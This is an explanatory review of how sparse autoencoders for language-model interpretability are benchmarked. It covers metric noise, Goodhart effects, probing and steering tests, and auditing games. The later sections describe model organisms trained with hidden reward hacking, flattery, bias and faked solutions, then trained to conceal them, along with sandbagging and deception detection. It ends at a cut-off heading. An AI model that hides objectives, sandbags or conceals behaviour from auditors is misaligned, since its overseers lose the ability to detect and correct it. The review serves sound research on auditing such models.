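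SAEBench, a public suite of tests, includes this score and several others. Chanin (2026), one of its creators, calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Its sparse probing test picks the few latents whose average activity differs most between, say, French text and other text, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with a single latent means the SAE has something close to a dedicated latent for the concept. The default version uses five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully.

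Another test, RAVEL, edits facts. For example, it replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The cause score measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score measures whether it still gives French as the language spoken there. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

Two more tests switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier to recognise a profession from biographies in which profession and gender always coincide, so the classifier can rely on either. It then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between this biased classifier and an unbiased one that closes as a result. If the biased classifier improves from 60 to 75 percent and the unbiased one gets 90, the score is 0.5. Targeted probe perturbation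 (TPP) trains one classifier for each of four professions and switches off the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the accuracy that classifier loses minus the average loss of the other three, so losses of 20 and 4 points give 0.16. A high TPP score means the SAE represents the professions with largely separate latents.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues (February 2026, since revised) tested whether an SAE that reconstructs well has learned the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and looked for a latent close to each true direction.

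In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained around 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent.

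Nearly all the features the SAEs found were common. Missing the others barely lowers explained variance because, under the frequency distribution that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of all activity. An SAE can therefore miss more than nine in ten features and still explain most of the variance. This matters for safety because a feature for something like deliberate deception would probably be rare.

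The TopK result shows that SAEs can recover some features in this setting. It also gives the clearest evidence against explained variance as a measure of recovery, since designs with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in how many features they found. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of each other, but TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on synthetic data with correlated features.

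### Baselines with random parts

The true features behind real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one half was random. They reasoned that if a score measures what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should easily beat the partly random ones. The table gives their average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

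| Version | Random | Still learned | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | Latents' directions | Encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Directions, within a cosine similarity of 0.8 | Encoder, and directions within that limit | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
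| Frozen Encoder | Encoder weights | Activation thresholds and directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the paper's summary, the best baseline for each score got 0.69 against the trained SAEs' 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder, which did much worse at editing, and the editing figure comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did worse at probing. The baselines were close to the trained SAEs but not generally equal to them, since across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

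Some of the editing comparisons are also weak evidence about either side. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

None of the baselines was completely random. The Frozen Decoder's directions came from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they carried some information about the model. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's latents could partly align with true features, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they have practically no chance of lining up closely with a given one, because none of the random starting directions will be close enough. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically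 have a similarity of about 0.02. However, when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to at most 0.31, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

Some scores ignore the decoder, so it also matters which half of the SAE is frozen. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a published SAE. Its probing accuracy stayed at 0.86 and its interpretability at 0.79, while its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The two baselines with restricted decoders were therefore free to learn the encoder, which the probing and interpretability scores depend on, although they learned it to suit random directions. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter comparison, and it did worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

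Chanin also tested an SAE with all-random weights, adjusted to have the right number of active latents. It scored clearly worse than the trained SAE on all six SAEBench metrics in his audit, so the metrics do respond to training. But its probing accuracy with five latents was 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. If guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, so a probing score means little without such a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

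They call their findings a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They are less careful about TopK. They conclude that its good recovery of features was an artefact of the synthetic data, because its partly random versions also score nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. But by their own argument, those scores cannot detect whether an SAE has recovered the features, so they cannot show whether TopK finds more real features than the other designs.

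### Interpretable latents from untrained models

A related check randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they drew every weight at random, and in another they kept the trained word embeddings (the input vectors that represent each word or word fragment) and randomised the rest. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every embedding.

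The paper's main interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones where the latent is active. For the larger models, SAEs trained on randomised models scored about as well as SAEs trained on the real models, and only the control scored near chance. The gap between randomised and real models was wider for the smallest models.

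Latents from the randomised models tended to be active on one or a few particular words, and this did not change in later layers. In the trained models, latents became less tied to single words from layer to layer. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a random network can produce one, because the same word always enters the network as the same vector.

The score may therefore reasonably measure how easy a latent is to describe, but it cannot show that the model learned the concept during training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned concepts in trained models. They suggest also measuring how abstract latents are. Their first attempt, which measured how a latent's activity is spread over different words, distinguished trained models from randomised ones.

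Another problem, which Smith and colleagues point out, is that the usual score samples latents uniformly, so it doesn't penalise an SAE whose most active latents are hard to interpret. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 latents that are each active on one word in 10,000 and score 0.9, and 100 latents that are each active on one word in five and score 0.55. The average over all latents is 0.90. But on a typical word, about 20 of the frequent latents are active and only one of the rare ones, so the average over active latents is 0.57. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each latent by how often it is active. Without such weights, a designer could raise the score by adding rare, simple latents and leaving the difficult material to a few frequently active ones.

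### How much of a score is noise

A score can measure the right thing and still vary too much from run to run to be useful for choosing between two SAEs. Chanin evaluated one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. From the standard deviation s of the five results, he estimated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

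| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

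By this standard, a gap of 0.03 in single-latent probing, such as the one between 0.69 and 0.72 above, would not be reliable if it came from one run of each SAE. The RAVEL score has low noise because the variations in its two components nearly cancel out. The components have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, far larger than that of their average, so a run that scores higher on cause must score lower on isolation by nearly the same amount.

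Progress on SAEs comes mostly from small changes, so Chanin also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds, and evaluated them repeatedly during training. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the four settings that were clearly distinguishable from noise. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of sae-probes. On single-latent sparse probing, a different setting scored highest for each of the three seeds. If the highest-scoring setting were random for each seed, that would happen 37.5 percent of the time.

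If the true quality of similar SAEs varied with a standard deviation of 0.003 and the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.009, the formula for regressional Goodhart implies that only a tenth of the highest-scoring SAE's lead would be real. A laboratory that kept the highest-scoring SAE each time would report steady gains while making very little progress.

The four SAEs may have been equally good, in which case a score's failure to separate them would not be a flaw. Chanin's experiment cannot rule this out, but it does show that a researcher who ran these tests once on such SAEs would still find that one scored best.

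The 113-dataset variant did best among the scores that go beyond reconstruction. In a second comparison, between four SAEs of clearly different designs, the differences it measured between SAEs were 5 to 7 times as large as its fluctuations during training. That ratio was at most about 4 for the five-dataset version and 14 for reconstruction error. Chanin credits the additional datasets and more careful tuning of the classifier. More datasets reduce noise, but they cannot show that probing accuracy is the right thing to measure. Smith and colleagues' main finding was that plain linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on the activations, beat SAE-based probes at detecting harmful requests.

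### Scores that fall as training proceeds

SCR and TPP have problems that more runs would not fix. Chanin followed the four SAEs of different designs through training on 1.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments). TPP fell during training for all four when 50 or more latents were switched off, though it rose when 10 or fewer were. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting of 10. Anyone using these scores at the wrong setting would conclude that training should have been stopped early.

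A falling score is not conclusive by itself, because training an SAE longer lowers its loss, and a lower loss can go with worse latents, as in the example of the angry customers. Synthetic data provides stronger evidence because quality is known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. He measured true quality by pairing latents with features and averaging how closely their directions agreed. He also built a perfect SAE directly from the features.

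| Score | Setting | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | 0.49 |
| SCR | 10 latents off | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents off | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 latents off | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents off | 0.60 |

SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although its result in the table looks reasonable at its usual setting. When 500 latents were turned off, better SAEs got lower SCR scores.

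The evidence on TPP is more mixed. At its usual setting of 10, TPP was unrelated to quality. At 500, the setting where the score fell during training on the real model, it correlated with quality at 0.60 on the synthetic data. But the correlation was 0.71 on a control task, where it should have been near zero because the task was built from features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

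Sparse probing passed this test, but it could only separate bad SAEs from decent ones, not decent ones from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs recognised single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words.

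### Scores based on human labels

More recently, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) proposed two scores for sparse autoencoders on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Both use concepts that people have already labelled. The matching score is based on the latent, or small group of latents, whose activity best agrees with a label such as "striped belly" in a collection of bird photographs. The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that are identical except for one attribute. The researchers made these pairs with an image-editing model and checked them by hand. If an edit turns a plain belly into a striped one, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off.

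Both scores dropped sharply when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three older measures did not reliably separate these cases, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

This test is easier than the one Korznikov and colleagues set, because the untrained SAE had learned nothing. The SAEBench scores in Chanin's audit also pass it. Nobody has yet reported the new scores for an SAE with only one half frozen. The new scores also depend on labels, so an overseer looking for a kind of deception that nobody has described would have no label to match.

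### Has optimisation damaged the scores?

So far, the evidence shows that the scores suffer from noise and poor validity. Noise explains most of the failures to separate similar SAEs. Explained variance is a poor measure of recovered features, interpretability scores are poor evidence of learning, and SCR has poor validity at its larger settings. These problems can arise without anyone optimising for the scores. Showing a Goodhart effect in the strict sense would require using an independent measure of quality to compare SAEs from before and after researchers began selecting on a score, and none of these studies did that.

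BatchTopK and JumpReLU are newer sparse autoencoder designs than TopK, and Korznikov and colleagues chose them for their main tests partly because of their leading SAEBench results. On synthetic data, both recovered far fewer features than TopK. The field may have selected designs that score better on the proxies but are worse at the original aim of recovering features. But the synthetic data may simply suit TopK, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation, that TopK's strict limit on active features for each input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

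The other hint comes from dictionary size, the number of latents in an SAE. When Klotz and colleagues trained larger TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, even after they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. TAPAScore peaked early and then fell steeply. A designer who chose the size by the matching score would pick an SAE whose latents respond less reliably when the attribute itself changes. This resembles extremal Goodhart, although TAPAScore is also a proxy.

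Smith and colleagues had already advised researchers to spend much less effort optimising the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They recommended picking a known defect of SAEs, working out its cause, and checking that a change removes it. They cited the Matryoshka design as a good sign. It made substantial progress on feature absorption, a defect in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specialised latent covers. But Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that missed more than 90 percent of the features in synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

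## Sparse autoencoders tested on practical tasks

Researchers can also judge SAEs by testing whether they outperform existing tools on a practical task. Smith and colleagues did this in their March 2025 project at Google DeepMind. They wanted a task that they could define without mentioning interpretability, that had an objective score and mattered to other people, and where SAEs might plausibly have an advantage. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a problem as hard as detecting deception in a model, they should already make something new possible.

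### Detecting harmful requests

The team chose the task of detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations. They compared the usual tool, a dense linear probe that can use every number in the activation vector, with sparse probes on a few SAE latents.

They expected SAEs to help most with out-of-distribution prompts, which differ in source or kind from the training data. A dense probe can learn coincidental patterns in its training data, such as punctuation that is more common in the harmful prompts. If an SAE has separate latents for danger and violence, a probe limited to a few latents should rely on those and keep working when the coincidental patterns are absent.

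The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. Some prompts contained a harmful request hidden in text designed to get past a model's refusals. Others contained alarming text as part of a harmless task, such as counting the words in that text. The team kept several of these styles out of the training data and tested the probes on them only in the out-of-distribution set.

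Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Dense probes on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes with a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and also did well on the validation data, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, where the team had predicted they would do better. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

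Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered AUROC by 0.001 on training data and 0.002 on test data of the same kind, but by 0.048 out of distribution. A drop of that size from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, up from one in 1,000. The reconstruction lacked information that the probe needed mainly on unfamiliar prompts, and a reconstruction score computed on familiar text would not reveal this.

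One weakness of the task as a test of SAEs was that the dense probe scored 0.999, so no other probe could do noticeably better. Smith and colleagues would have considered it a good sign if an SAE probe had scored almost as well while working in a different way, but the task could not have revealed an advantage that appears only when dense probes fail.

### Harder conditions and stronger baselines

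In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5 percent, flipping up to half the labels, or changing the test prompts, for example by translating them.

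For the first two conditions, the researchers imitated a practitioner choosing a classifier. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAEs are useful, the second test score should be higher. In the other two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

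SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of the conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding candidates can lower test scores through regressional Goodhart, because some of the added probes win on validation data by luck.

One latent that seemed to represent living rooms failed out of distribution. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

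Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. On 60 of the datasets, such probes won 19.6 percent of the time against baselines that used only the last token, compared with 2.2 percent for SAE probes that were also limited to the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to weight, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 percent, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from using more of the text.

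The result most relevant to Goodhart's law comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had improved on the field's usual measure, reconstruction at a given sparsity, but their probing scores rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. SAEs with more active latents also made better probes, so sparsity itself made SAEs less useful for this task. This comparison is better evidence of a gap between proxy and purpose than the audits of SAE scores, because it tests successive designs on a measure that their designers had not been optimising. It doesn't show whether reconstruction once tracked usefulness and stopped, or never tracked it. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that probing performance is still a proxy.

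### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers can also use a latent to change what a model writes, by adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from the published descriptions of the SAEs' latents, so each concept had a latent whose label matched it.

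A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (r) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that ignores the concept scores 0. *AxBench* also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

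| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction per concept | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
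| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference-in-means, about the simplest method possible, averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks, but prompting was far better than either at steering. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83 percent of the SAE-steered responses got a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

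The detection results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear. When Wu and colleagues chose each latent using the training examples instead of its label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing nine tenths of the gap to the best method. Many suitable latents existed under other labels. Detection was also a fairly easy test. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.914, because the vocabulary of the AI-written examples tended to reveal the concept.

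Better detection did not bring better steering, however. The linear probe is the clearest example, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers an explanation for SAEs. Researchers usually choose a latent by a description of the texts that activate it, but such descriptions are a poor guide to the latent's effect on the model's output. Choosing latents by that effect instead closed most of the gap with the simple baselines. Automated interpretability scores have the same problem, because they rate descriptions of when a latent is active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the latents most strongly statistically associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

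The most direct challenge to *AxBench* is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), which matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, the steering score came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but was still below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on the old concepts, and the new ones may be easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, which they think easier concepts cannot fully explain. But they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each run, whereas *AxBench* sampled concepts from the whole list. Their results therefore support the claim that some SAE latents steer well, but not that a typical one does. They also describe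 steering as controlled damage to a model and doubt its value in commercial products.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports another negative result. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with SAE latents. The two versions acted on different layers, so the survey cautions against attributing the whole gap to the SAE.

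### DeepMind's decision and Marks's objection

Smith and colleagues found their own probing result disheartening, but it was not enough to make them change course. They also considered the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, *AxBench*, and a study in which SAEs did worse than baselines at unlearning. They thought the few successes against proper baselines seemed niche, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They argued that compelling uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

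The team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it, though they didn't call SAEs useless. They recommended optimizing less for sparsity and reconstruction, and studying what limits SAEs on practical tasks and how to train them more efficiently.

The four studies behind this decision were not fully independent. Two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and another co-wrote the unlearning study. *AxBench* came from a separate group, mostly at Stanford.

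Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with the team's interpretation of its probing experiment. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly broke activations down into understandable concepts, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense probes. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

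Two examples show why he could be right. Suppose the label "harmful" depends equally on 100 independent concepts, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents can capture at most a fifth of the variation, so its correlation with the label is at most √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while a dense probe can combine all 100 directions. In the second example, an early version of the team's own data included questions only in the harmless prompts. A perfect SAE would have a latent for question marks, and a sparse probe trained on that data could have used it to predict which prompts were harmless. Smith and colleagues concede they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat dense probes out of distribution.

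Neel Nanda, a member of the team, replied that the probing work was not the only reason he had changed his mind. His view rested on several failed applications, known defects such as missing features, and the small number of successes outside discovery. He would have been content with SAE probes that performed nearly as well as dense ones, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

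The probes on reconstructed activations support Nanda on one point, that the SAEs miss some information. Marks's argument about small sets of concepts does not apply to these probes, because they could use everything in the reconstruction. If the SAEs had missed nothing, the probes would have lost no accuracy, but they lost 0.048 out of distribution. Researchers may be able to fix this defect. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of known concepts, while sparse coding, which solves for the latents separately for each input, recovers them.

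Marks also thought some of the negative results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. A probe that serves only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so when it beats an SAE, the task did not need interpretability. He proposed a different test, where people read descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. His example was the task behind the SCR score, which is to recognise professions from biographies. A person who reads the descriptions can switch off the gender latents without any examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive.

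Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks where their SAE probes generalised badly. They asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. On two of the tasks this raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the prompts changed.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) had more success in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, although they did not use SAEs. They trained dense probes to recognise deception in role-play and tested them on three other kinds. AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The near-perfect result for harmful requests evidently does not carry over to every safety problem. They then had a language model describe the 100 main principal components of the activations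 and rate how well each would transfer to other settings. Using only the 19 best-rated components raised the probes' AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading tests and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. They tested only one model and one training dataset, but the larger gain fits Marks's view that descriptions can help a classifier generalise. Nobody has yet shown that SAE latents would do this better than principal components, which take much less computation.

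### Finding what nobody was looking for

The early mistake with question marks is also the best example of SAEs helping the DeepMind team. The team inspected the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one of the strongest seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to the flaw in the data. They corrected it before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned the shortcut too and done worse on new prompts, so the reported scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

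Kantamneni and colleagues found two more flaws this way. In a dataset for telling apart AI-written and human text, a latent for punctuation scored 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent flagged as ungrammatical some sentences that were labelled grammatical. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25 percent of the labels.

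They later found that logistic regression could expose both flaws. To find the punctuation flaw, they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checked where it responded most strongly. SAEs still had two advantages. Descriptions of their latents were already available online, and an SAE can reveal several separate patterns in a dataset, while a single probe tends to show only the strongest.

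*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) bases a general defence of SAEs on this kind of use. It argues that the negative results concern known concepts, where a researcher can collect examples and train a probe directly, and that SAEs are more promising for finding unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or a new predictor of a health outcome. Smith and colleagues largely agree, and were most hopeful about using SAEs to investigate puzzling failures in models.

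Some newer results suggest that the negative verdict on known tasks was also too broad. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), SAE features scored 0.03 to 0.30 higher than dense ones on the paper's measure when matching entries in one library of formal mathematical proofs with their counterparts in three others. On seven programming languages, SAE features did about as well as dense ones or slightly worse, and a plain text comparison beat them every time. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports using SAE directions to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and removing some of those directions to make a model more resistant to harmful prompts without weakening its general reasoning.

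Discovery is harder to score than probing because researchers do not know in advance what there is to find. They can avoid this problem by auditing models with deliberately planted flaws, and SAEs have helped investigators in one such audit. But according to Marks, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in that audit.

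## Tests with a planted answer in interpretability

The audit Marks described was an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, after the species that biologists keep for experiments. The first team knows the flaw, so it can check whether an auditor's report is correct, whereas SAEs trained on real language models have no known correct answer to check against.

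Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the game in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the grading. They planted it with synthetic documents, which are texts written to be training data, and then trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

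This result shows that people can find a planted objective, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability tools. The auditors received a dataset in which a small fraction of the texts were the suspicious documents used to plant the objective. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind interpretability team points out that some solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search", the search by meaning that Marks considered a good baseline. Developers have their own training data and can legitimately search it to audit a model, but there may be no documents describing a flaw that arose by accident. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the search would work on a real case, though they still think the game offered useful lessons about finding hidden goals.

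To measure what a tool contributes, researchers have to run the same auditing game with and without it. Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by using AI agents as the auditors (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 model organisms, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 14 hidden behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The team planted each behaviour using either transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that only shows good examples of concealment or a stronger one that also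 penalises confessions. The models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts before this step and about 2 percent after the stronger method.

The auditor is an agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judges whether any of them is correct. The agent can always chat with the target, and most versions have one extra tool. Black-box tools use only the target's text, while white-box tools read or change its activations. Each version of the agent audited each model 16 times, or 896 runs in all.

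| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues raw text, without the format of a chat | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target's answers have to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three, unscaffolded | The agent writes the prompts itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
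| Petri | Summaries of 50 conversations between the target and an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | Adds a direction meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" here means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the target's outputs to the agent.

White-box tools helped only with the easiest targets. Among models given the milder concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for those trained on documents but made almost no difference for those trained on transcripts. Among models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit in any group.

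The best single-model result for SAEs came from a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The default agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE features found it in 8. The agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. The team had used this model and 11 others to tune its tools, so the SAE result does not come from a held-out test.

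The best tool also depends on the planting method, and the overall averages don't show how much. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies an average of only about 31 percent on the two groups trained on transcripts. A model that learned about its behaviour from raw documents may well reveal that behaviour when continuing raw text. On the hardest group, trained on transcripts with the stronger concealment method, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with more models of this kind could rank the tools differently.

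Black-box methods also did well in *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that varies whether models explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. *Pando* warns that an apparent gain from a white-box tool may come only from better questioning, so it compares each tool with a black-box auditor that sees the same answers. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models.

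### Whether a tool's score predicts the auditor's success

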